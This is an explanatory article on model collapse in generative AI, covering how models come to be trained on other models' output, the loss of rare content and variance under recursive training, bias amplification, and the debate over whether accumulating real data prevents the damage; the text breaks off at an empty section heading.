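# Model collapse and the reliability of AI systems: loss of rare content, growth of bias and narrowing of outputs

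## How models come to be trained on the output of other models

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a program that produces text, images or other content resembling the examples it learned from. The first such models learned almost entirely from material that people had made. People now publish model output in bulk, and developers also generate it to use as training data, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Researchers worry about what this does to rare content, to the biases already in the data and to the variety of what models produce. All three affect whether a person with an unusual question, or from a small group, can rely on a model's answer.

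### Distributions, samples and tails

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines a generative model as a probability distribution that training brings close to the unknown distribution of real data. A language model works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To produce text, the software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the next-token probabilities, then adds it to the passage and repeats.

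Most systems adjust the learned distribution before sampling from it, using a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, while a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. If two continuations have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 99 and 1 percent. Image generators have similar controls. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, group them under the name "sampling bias" because each one makes pictures look better but reduces their variety.

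The tail of a distribution is the part made up of rare items. Suppose that "spelk", a word used in north-east England for a splinter, makes up one in every ten million words of a training text. A model that had learned the language perfectly would produce it at the same rate. Ten million words of that model's output would contain "spelk" once on average, but there is about a 37 percent chance that they would not contain it. In that case, a second model trained only on those ten million words would have no evidence that the word exists. "Splinter" is thousands of times more common, so it would almost certainly appear. A rare disease in a collection of medical records can be lost in the same way as "spelk".

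In a sample of M items, anything with a probability below 1/M turns up less than once on average. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) state this general rule for a simple distribution in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A figure in the paper's supplement shows two distributions, one with much fatter tails than the other, that look the same once a finite sample has cut off everything below that probability. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that in simple models of word frequency, the time before a word disappears grows roughly in line with how often it occurred in the original text.

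### Four routes into the training set

Training data that a model produced is called synthetic data, whether someone made it on purpose or picked it up by accident. Developers pick it up by accident when they scrape text and images in bulk from the web, where people post model output, often with no sign of where it came from. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several older image generators in LAION-5B, a public collection that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Scraped output may also come from models other than the new model's own predecessor. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this unintended exchange between different models as a separate problem.

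Developers also generate training data deliberately, either because real data are scarce, as in geophysics, or because real records would expose private details, as in medicine. Alemohammad and colleagues give more weight to another motive, the worry that ever larger models are using up the supply of real data. One well-known synthetic collection, TinyStories, contains about 470 million tokens of short stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) used it as the original, "real" data in the language experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so "real" data in this literature are not always written by humans. Some developers now use only synthetic data, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model this way.

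A third route is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually because the small one is cheaper to run. Distillation is usually a single step rather than a loop, but it can still pass on more than the developer intended. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and then trained a student on teacher output that had nothing to do with owls. The student picked up the preference as long as both models had started from the same base model.

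In the last route, people make the material but models label some of it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a photo site where some users let a model tag their pictures. When developers scrape the site to train the next tagging model, the new model learns partly from the old model's guesses. Google's researchers had the same problem with machine translation and began to watermark their system's translations so that they could keep them out of later training data. Paid labellers may also submit model output. The newsletter Import AI (June 2023) carried the headline "chatGPT eats MTurk", referring to Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks such as labelling.

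Labels also give the clearest example of bias amplification, in which a model's output shows a stronger group association or imbalance than the data it learned from. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with no visible difference between the two. A model built to be right as often as possible will label every woman a nurse, because that is the more likely answer for each photograph. The share labeled as nurses rises from two-thirds to all, and the new labels go into the next training set. A model that instead labeled a random two-thirds as nurses would make more individual mistakes but preserve the overall ratio.

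### Building the next training set

One turn of the loop, called a generation, consists of training a model, sampling from it, and using the samples to train the next model. The outcome over many generations depends heavily on what else goes into each new training set, and researchers have studied three main ways of building that set. The names for these come from Gerstgrasser and colleagues and from *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024).

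Suppose the first model learns from 1,000 human documents and every model in the series then produces 1,000 more. Under "replace", each new model learns only from the latest batch, so from the second model on there is no human text. Under "accumulate", each new model learns from every document so far. The tenth model learns from 10,000 documents, including all 1,000 human ones, though the human share shrinks with each model. Under "subsample", documents also accumulate, but each model learns from a random draw of fixed size. If the draw is 1,000 documents, the tenth model learns from about 100 human ones.

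None of these scenarios exactly matches what developers do. Kazdan and colleagues object to "replace" because nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and they concede that "accumulate" may also be unrealistic because it needs more computing power at every generation. They introduced "subsample" for the case in which the supply of text outgrows the budget for training on it. Shumailov's group had already simulated both "accumulate" and "subsample", for a simple bell curve, in their supplement. All three scenarios also leave out the new text that people keep writing. Alemohammad and colleagues included new human data in a "fresh data loop", in which every generation gets new real data along with the synthetic data, and distinguished it from loops with a fixed stock of real data.

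### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token. A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens each time. The choice of text matters because a model can get steadily better at predicting its predecessor's output while getting worse at predicting what people write.

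Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use two further measures in *Position*. Population risk is a model's expected error over all real data, E[ℓ(f(x))], where x is an item drawn from the real distribution, f is the model and ℓ is the error on that item. Tail risk is the same expectation taken over rare real data only. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that rare material makes up 1 percent of the data and that a model has the same expected error on rare and common material. If its successor's error doubles on the rare material and falls by 2 percent on the rest, tail risk doubles while population risk falls by about 1 percent.

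### Early collapse, late collapse and mode collapse

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution, so rare content starts to disappear while most output looks as it did before. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original, often with so little variance that the outputs are nearly all alike. The 2023 version of their paper described the model in late collapse as also blurring separate parts of the original distribution into each other. Other researchers define the term differently, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions across 28 papers.

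Mode collapse means that a single model's outputs cluster around a few typical answers, which are the peaks, or modes, of its distribution. Unlike model collapse, it can happen without training on model output. Researchers first noticed it in generative adversarial networks, image generators that developers train by setting two networks against each other. It can also appear in chatbots after post-training, the tuning on instructions, human preferences or rewards that follows pretraining and turns a raw language model into an assistant. Recursive training is one of several possible causes, since late model collapse also narrows outputs in much the same way. A user who gets the same joke from a chatbot ten times in a row has seen something like mode collapse, but can't tell from the jokes whether synthetic training data contributed to it.

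Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from two other related problems. Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites what a model learned for an old one, and data poisoning requires an attacker who plants harmful examples. Model collapse can happen without a new task or an attacker.

### Where the term came from

Taori and Hashimoto wrote about "data feedback" in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the name "model collapse" the following year in a preprint called *The Curse of Recursion*. They explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they had first called the effect "model dementia" but changed the name after an objection from a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia. They asked Google's chatbot Bard for a new title, and *The Curse of Recursion* was one of its five suggestions. The version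 published in *Nature* in July 2024 includes an experiment on a small language model.

Alemohammad and colleagues posted their own paper on 4 July 2023 and named the condition "model autophagy disorder", or MAD, though "model collapse" became the usual name. Autophagy is Greek for self-eating. In Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, Richard Baraniuk, who led the work, called MAD the more apt term, by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle.

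### Three views of the danger

Shumailov and colleagues, Alemohammad and colleagues, and Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe argue that the loss is inherent in the process, because each round of sampling and fitting drops some of the rare content, and that only a continuing supply of real data can hold off the damage. In *Model Collapse Demystified*, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe describe models that degrade until they are useless.

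Gerstgrasser et al., Kazdan et al. and Schaeffer et al. argue that the danger of model collapse is overstated, because developers add synthetic data to their human data rather than replacing it, which keeps average error from growing without limit. Schaeffer et al. still expect models to lose some rare content, but leave open how much and how fast.

A third view is that the harm falls on particular groups, as stereotypes grow stronger in the data and the models, and that this can happen even while average scores hold steady or improve. Taori and Hashimoto made a similar argument before the term model collapse existed. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) make one in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* for language models trained on their own synthetic biographies.

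## The view that repeated training on model output erases rare content

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a series of models trained on each other's output will lose rare content even under nearly ideal conditions. They trace the loss to three sources of error. Sampling error arises because each training set is finite and leaves out some rare items. Limited expressiveness means that a model can't represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two separate peaks. Imperfect learning comes from faults in the training procedure, such as a poorly chosen objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Better models and training methods could reduce the last two errors, but sampling error affects even a model that learns its training set perfectly, so the claim that the loss is inevitable depends mostly on sampling error.

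### How resampling loses rare items

In the "replace" scenario with a perfect learner, each model learns the exact frequencies in its training set, then generates a training set of the same size for its successor. An item with probability q is absent from M independent draws with probability (1 − q)^M. If the item occurred k times among the M items of the previous training set, then q = k/M, and for large M the probability of losing it is about e^−k. This is about 37 percent for an item that occurred once, the same as for "spelk", and below 1 percent for an item that occurred five times.

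Over several generations the counts themselves wander. An item that occurred once may occur three times in the next training set and once in the one after. Each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next set, and that number averages one and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. Let x be the probability that the line descending from a single copy has died out after a given number of generations. The line will have died out one generation later if every copy that the first one leaves has a line that dies out in the time remaining. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives the rule

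x_new = e^(x_old − 1), starting from x = 0.

The first three steps give 0.37, 0.53 and 0.63, and the tenth gives 0.84. An item that started with k copies disappears only when all k lines have died out, which happens with probability x^k.

| Occurrences in the original text | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 generations | Gone after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
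| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none | 14% |

By this calculation, an item that occurred ten times has an even chance of having disappeared by generation 27, and one that occurred 100 times has an even chance by about generation 286. Suresh and colleagues proved this roughly linear relationship between an item's original count and how long it lasts. They also showed that an item with k original occurrences survives n generations with probability of at least about 1 − e^(−k/n). They tested the result on n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous few words in the training text. With a million tokens of Wikipedia text per generation, the number of distinct words left stayed close to their bounds. They consider the result partly reassuring because even moderately common words would take a great many rounds to lose.

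This process doesn't favor common items over rare ones. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a rare form's expected share of the text stays the same from one generation to the next. Only about 16 percent of the items that occurred once survive ten generations, but the survivors average a little over six copies each, so the average across all the original items is still one. Rare items disappear because their counts fluctuate by chance and a count that reaches zero can't recover. Because resampling alone favors no item, it gives no reason to expect a bias to grow in any particular direction.

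Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift. In a small, isolated population, a gene variant can die out by chance even if it does its carriers no harm. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the parallel with language models, with words in place of gene variants. Drift ends in "fixation", when one variant has displaced all the others. Shumailov and colleagues prove the equivalent for a model that learns perfectly. Given unlimited generations, its output is eventually a single repeated item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so an item with probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also proves that a simple language model always collapses completely if it trains only on synthetic data. Complete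 collapse takes a number of generations on the order of the number of tokens in each training set, which is about a million in Suresh and colleagues' Wikipedia test, but rare words disappear long before then.

The derivation assumes that a model gives zero probability to any word missing from its training set. Real language models give every token at least a little probability, so a lost word could in principle return. Riis argues that the damage then appears in longer phrases. When a counting model has lost a rare phrase, it predicts from shorter contexts, so its text stays fluent but becomes more generic. In Riis's example, a model trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction predicts each word from the previous two. Over ten generations, the rare two-word contexts disappeared and the model had to rely on shorter ones.

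Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the loss in an actual model comes from resampling. Le used the same kind of model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 tokens per generation. After 12 generations, about 80 percent of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) had disappeared. Le compared this with a simulation that used no language model and only redrew words according to their frequencies. With no fitted parameters, the simulation predicted the share of rare words remaining to within 0.03 at every generation. The model's sentences also became incoherent. Perplexity on human text rose almost eightfold for Darwin and fourfold for Melville, and one late sample in the Darwin series reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

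### How variance shrinks to nothing

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous quantities, such as people's heights. Someone fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to a sample, draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve, fits another curve to that, and so on. They assume the standard unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. As the number of generations n grows,

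Σ_n → 0 with probability 1, and E[W₂²(N(μ_n, Σ_n), D₀)] → ∞.

Here μ_n and Σ_n are the fitted mean and variance, D₀ is the original data, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The fitted distribution narrows toward a single point, and its average squared distance from the original data grows without limit.

The variance shrinks even though every estimate of it is unbiased. If each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average multiplier would be 1, but one increase and one decrease would leave only 75 percent of the original variance. In most runs the variance would shrink toward zero, while in a few it would grow so large that the average across runs stayed the same.

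Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyze a bell curve whose mean is already known. With n samples per generation, the expected squared error of the estimated variance after T generations is [(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]σ⁴, where σ² is the true variance. This error grows without limit, even though the probability that the estimated variance lies below any positive threshold approaches 1. The average error grows because the estimated variance becomes very large in rare runs, while in a typical run it shrinks toward zero. Suresh and colleagues show that when the mean is estimated too, it eventually settles in a single run because the variance shrinks toward zero.

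The speed again depends on the sample size. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run loses about 63 percent of its variance in 100 generations. With a million samples per generation, the same loss would take about a million generations. The theorem establishes where the process ends, but with datasets of the size developers use, resampling alone would take a very long time to get there.

The view also assumes that the sample size stays fixed. Xu and colleagues show that the error in an estimated mean is a sum of contributions from all generations, each inversely proportional to that generation's sample size. If every generation draws twice as many samples as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the error from fitting the original data. To keep the total finite, sample sizes need to grow only slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number if the estimates are unbiased,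 but substantial bias requires faster growth. Increasing the sample size this way limits the error without new human data, but it takes more and more computation and can't restore anything missing from the first sample.

### The *Nature* experiment on a language model

In the *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on real articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which made up a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They repeated the whole series five times with different random seeds.

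When later generations received no original training text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance got only slightly worse. That version also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text was not the only difference between the two.

The researchers also scored the later models' text by how likely the first model was to produce it. Later generations produced more and more text that scored as very likely, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the prompt was a passage about who designed medieval English church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled paragraph about revival architecture, and the model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

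Repeated phrases in the models' output might have caused the collapse, so Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repetition, which pushed the models into less likely continuations. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, and the models were at least as prone to collapse.

The way the models generated text complicates the result. Shumailov and colleagues used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and returns the highest-scoring one at the end. Unlike ordinary sampling, this favors likely wording from the first generation on, so some of the narrowing comes from the search method rather than sampling error. However, every synthetic passage continued real Wikipedia text, which gave each generation some contact with human writing.

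Le repeated the experiment with the same model and articles, but sampled at a temperature of 1 and gave the model no human text as a prompt. After ten generations on its own output, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, so the decline does not depend on beam search. However, the model's training text still had 59 percent of its original rare words, whereas the resampling simulation had predicted only 33 percent. Selecting likely text removed far more rare words. When Le kept only the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of the rare words remained, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half.

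Le suspected that the extra rare words came from OPT's original training. As in the *Nature* experiment, every generation had started again from the same model, pretrained on a large amount of human text. To test this explanation, Le used abstracts of language-research papers written after OPT's training and gave each generation 30 percent human text. Some series restarted from the pretrained model every time, and others continued from the previous generation's weights. Compared with a series that used only human text, the restarted models gave rare words probabilities about 38 percent lower and common words probabilities about 19 percent lower. The models that continued from earlier weights gave rare words probabilities about 56 percent lower. This supports Le's explanation and means that the *Nature* design prevented some of the loss by restarting every generation from a model trained on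 human text.

Continuing from earlier weights can preserve more knowledge than restarting. Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and tested how many of their home cities the models learned. With 30 percent human text, models that restarted each time learned 19 percent of the home cities, while a series trained only on human text learned 55 percent. Models that kept their predecessors' weights learned 65 percent, because each one added new facts to those already stored in its weights, which avoided the losses that came from passing facts on as text.

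Rare content can also disappear faster than the resampling calculation suggests, because models learn imperfectly. Le trained a small neural network from scratch on 60,000 characters of Darwin's writing, processing the text one character at a time. The network misspelled most rare words the first time it generated them, so the correct spelling was missing from the next network's training data. After six generations, only 4 percent of the rare words were left.

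### Quality and variety in images

Alemohammad and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this view outside language. They trained their image generators from scratch in every generation, so no pretrained model could bring back lost content. They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. A model that keeps producing one excellent portrait would have high precision and very low recall.

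One series of models was trained on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, using only synthetic images after the first generation. Without sampling bias, precision and recall both fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces became more visible with each generation. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible.

They then repeated the training with sampling bias, set by a parameter λ, where 1 means ordinary sampling and lower values mean stronger bias. At 0.7, the faces gained in precision but lost variety faster than without bias. At 0.8, the digit generator ended up producing essentially one example of each digit. Each was legible, so a person checking the images one at a time would have noticed nothing wrong.

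For a bell curve, each generation multiplies the variance by the setting λ. Ten generations at λ = 0.8 would leave 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the original variance even with unlimited samples, whereas chance losses shrink as datasets grow. For models trained on very large datasets, sampling bias therefore threatens variety more than the resampling error in the theorems does.

Alemohammad and colleagues also tried keeping the original real images in every training set. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when face generators trained on a growing pool of synthetic images from all earlier generations. Researchers who think the danger is overstated dispute how far this result applies when data accumulates. Adding new real images in every generation worked better. With enough of them, quality and variety stopped declining and settled at a level that did not depend on how good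 the first model was. When real data were scarce, small amounts of synthetic data sometimes helped, because they carried over information from real images that earlier models had trained on. In simulations with bell curves, stronger sampling bias reduced the amount of synthetic data a model could use before the data did harm.

The generating procedure of diffusion models, a common type of image generator, is a further source of loss. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so the software stops slightly early and leaves a trace of noise in the result. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this trace builds up over generations even if each model learns its data perfectly. If half of each training set is new real data, half of the eventual output distribution carries one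 round of this noise, a quarter carries two rounds, an eighth carries three, and so on. Fine detail fades before broad structure. In theory, the build-up disappears if developers stop closer to the end in each successive generation.

### What a missing tail does to later training

A model that has lost part of the tail is also a poor source of training data. Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training set grows, usually along a predictable curve. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works out how that curve changes when a model generates the training data.

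They assume that items follow a power law, as words do, with the i-th most common item having a probability proportional to i^−β. A larger β makes probabilities fall faster, so the tail of rare items is thinner. Their simplest model is a lookup table that answers correctly for every item it has seen and wrongly for every other item. When the model is trained on T real examples, its error is proportional to T^−(1−1/β), so more data always help.

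Now suppose that the examples come from another model, which itself learned from T₀ real examples. That model will mostly produce items up to a rank of about k = T₀^(1/β), because it probably never saw the rarer ones. The error of the new lookup table becomes roughly

T^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1).

Only the first term shrinks as the synthetic dataset grows. With β = 1.5 and a million original examples, the cutoff k is about 10,000 and the second term is about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Generating ten times as much text would do almost nothing to bring the error below that level, because none of the text would contain the missing items. If every generation trains on T₀ examples from the one before, the second term is added again each time, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

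Common sampling settings reduce rare content further. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 90 percent, and discards the rest. A temperature below 1 removes no tokens, but unlike drift, it lowers a rare word's expected share in every generation, and the effect compounds. If each generation learned perfectly from its predecessor and sampled at a temperature of 0.9, a word that started out 1,000 times rarer than another would be about 400 million times rarer after ten generations.

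Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They divided Wikipedia text into about 2.2 million passages of 128 tokens, gave the model the first 96 tokens of each and had it write the other 32, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9. Fine-tuning on the first synthetic dataset helped, but less than fine-tuning on real text, and the second dataset helped much less than the first. They saw a similar effect in a smaller network that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The network learned new divisors in bursts when trained on real examples, but some of these skills never appeared when it trained on another network's answers. These tests combined the effects of finite data and the sampling settings, so they don't show how much of the loss would remain with unrestricted sampling.

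Much of the damage disappeared when Dohmatob and colleagues mixed 2 percent of the original text into the Llama2 training sets. In their theory of the lookup table, if a share π of the data is real, the error stays on a plateau until the dataset reaches a size of about k^β/π. It then begins to fall again because the real part is large enough to supply the missing tail. In the case above, with 2 percent real data, the dataset would have to reach about 50 million examples. Adding items just past the cutoff can restore normal progress, but adding only much rarer items leaves a gap after the cutoff, so the error stays on the plateau.

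### Why a small constant share of synthetic data may matter

That recovery depends on the synthetic examples being correct, even if incomplete. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines synthetic examples that are wrong, and its abstract states that even 1 percent of synthetic data can lead to model collapse. The paper uses "model collapse" to mean that larger training sets eventually stop improving the model, not that output turns into nonsense or rare words disappear.

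The result comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The features follow a Gaussian distribution. Real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but a different set of weights produces the synthetic labels, so those labels are off in a consistent way. The learner doesn't know which examples are synthetic. With many more examples than features, its error on real data is approximately

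σ²d/n + p₂²c²,

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features, σ² is the noise in the labels, p₂ is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic labels are. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, as long as p₂ and c² remain the same.

If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 percent leaves a floor of 0.0001, which does not equal the ordinary error until the dataset has 10,000 examples per feature. With a synthetic share of 50 percent, the floor is 0.25 and equals the ordinary error at four examples per feature. The "even 1 percent" claim is therefore true in the limit of very large datasets, but the harm from 1 percent can be very small. Better synthetic data would also lower the floor by reducing c².

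Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the error floor unless the weight is zero. Dohmatob and colleagues show that with enough real data, the best weight for synthetic examples with a consistent error approaches zero. This is a strong argument against mixing in such data if developers cannot find or correct the bad examples.

The effect of synthetic data also depended on model size. In a simplified version of a neural network, poor synthetic data harmed larger models more, but this trend could reverse once a model had more adjustable parameters than training examples. Tests with versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fit this pattern. When trained only on synthetic children's stories, deeper versions did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

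The experiments support the theory unevenly. In small networks that recognized handwritten digits, the error leveled off as the training set grew, and the effect faded only when the synthetic share approached zero. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, mixing in synthetic stories only slowed the improvement, though Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau, or at least very slow progress, with more data. The "original" stories in that test, like those in TinyStories, were written by a language model, in this case Mixtral.

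Later experiments with larger models show limits to this result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale pretraining on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting real text. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those in the collapse literature, but rephrased documents mixed with natural text did not. A model rephrasing a document takes its content from that document, while a model writing a textbook passage has to supply the content itself, so its errors and omissions can more easily enter the training data.

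## The view that the danger is overstated

The steepest declines in experiments on model collapse come from the "replace" scenario, in which old data are discarded as new synthetic data are generated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that discarding the old data causes the collapse, and that models avoid it when synthetic data are added to the original data instead. Kazdan and colleagues quote a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who observed that nobody will replace the Mona Lisa or *The Lord of the Rings* with model output, so the classics will stay in the training data. Gerstgrasser's team counts a series of models as having avoided collapse if its error on real data stays below some fixed limit over any number of generations, even if that limit is higher than the first model's error.

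### Why keeping old data limits the error

Suppose someone estimates the average height in a country from 100 people, draws 100 synthetic heights around that estimate, and averages those to get the next estimate. Each round adds a new, independent sampling error, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first estimate. If the person instead averages all the heights gathered so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its sampling error then shifts the estimate by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the expected squared error.

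Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression. With T examples per generation, d features and label noise of variance σ², the expected error of the nth model is

replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The share of real data falls toward zero, but the later batches still scatter around an estimate that began with the real data. For the same reason, accumulation never corrects the first model's error, all of which carries over into every later batch.

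The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference by itself. If each model gets as much data as under "accumulate", but all of it comes from the previous model, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, who had proved the "replace" formula, pointed this out to Gerstgrasser's team. The table compares these cases with an entirely real training set of the same size. It assumes far more examples than features and sets the first model's error to 1.

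| Generation | Replace | Growing set, all from the previous model | Accumulate | Growing set, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. It also assumes that the features are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and that every generation reuses the same feature values, so only the labels are synthetic. Each generation must add the same number of examples, at least d + 2, with the same amount of label noise as the real data.

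Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. Ott (2025), in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, drew new features in every generation and proved that under "accumulate" the fitted model stabilizes in almost every run, as well as on average. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the π²/6 limit to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Their result holds as the dataset becomes very large while the number of parameters stays fixed, and it assumes that the fitting method would find the right answer with enough real data. Neural networks with billions of parameters are far from meeting those conditions.

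Kazdan and colleagues calculated the exact long-run effect of accumulation on the variance of a bell curve. With n samples per generation, the expected variance levels off at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of the original. For 100 samples, this is about 98 percent, whereas a typical run under "replace" loses 63 percent of its variance in 100 generations. So in this case accumulation preserves variety as well as limiting average error.

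All of these results concern errors that are equally likely to go in either direction. Kazdan and colleagues found that a consistent distortion behaves differently. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Each round of sampling from the result blurs the data slightly. If the bumps keep the same width, the blur builds up without limit even under "accumulate", though very slowly. Making the bumps narrower as the dataset grows, as statisticians normally do, stops the build-up.

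Sampling bias is a distortion of this kind too. Suppose every new batch has only 80 percent of the variance of the data its model was trained on. After ten synthetic batches, replacing the old data each time leaves 11 percent of the original variance, while an accumulated dataset still has about 66 percent. After 100 batches, the accumulated dataset has about 43 percent. Keeping the old data greatly slows this kind of narrowing but doesn't limit how far it can go.

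### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their argument on language models that they trained from scratch on TinyStories. They used a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and three versions of Llama 2 with 12 to 125 million. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the next model started again from random weights.

Under "replace", GPT-2's perplexity on the original kind of story rose from 6.2 to 10.9 by the fourth model and to 18.4 by the tenth. Under "accumulate", it fell slightly, to 5.7 by the fourth model. The largest Llama model's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 9.3 under "replace" and fell to 4.9 under "accumulate". With the sampling temperature lowered to 0.3, perplexity under "replace" reached 337 by the fourth model and about 19,000 by the tenth. Under "accumulate", it was 5.8 for the fourth model.

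The team also ran the growing, all-synthetic version. In line with the theory, GPT-2's perplexity reached 8.8 by the fourth model, which is better than under plain replacement but worse than at the start.

Some of the improvement under "accumulate" probably came from extra training. Each model made one pass over a dataset that kept growing, so later models trained for more steps. With a fifth of the stories, perplexity fell by about a quarter over four generations. When every model made three passes over the data, it fell by only about 11 percent. Stories at a kindergarten reading level also contain few rare words or unusual facts, so an average score on them is a weak test of whether models lose rare content.

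The other two experiments used different kinds of data. In the first, a diffusion model learned the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules from 40,000 examples. Under "replace", the model got worse in the first synthetic generation and then changed little, while under "accumulate" its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations.

In the second, an image generator called a variational autoencoder learned from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the model ended up generating essentially a single face. Under accumulation, it kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but the error still rose slowly and the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. When given real photographs to reconstruct, the same model reproduced glasses and hats accurately, so it could still represent these details but rarely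 produced them unprompted. Rare content was therefore lost even under accumulation, the scenario that is supposed to be safe, and the average error doesn't reveal this loss.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also acknowledge, but do not explain, a result that conflicts with theirs. Martínez and colleagues had trained a different kind of image generator on a much smaller dataset, and it deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. This seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as all the earlier data combined.

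Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 pairs of instructions and responses. Over ten generations, the error rose when each generation's data replaced the earlier data and stayed under control when the data accumulated.

### When the training budget is fixed

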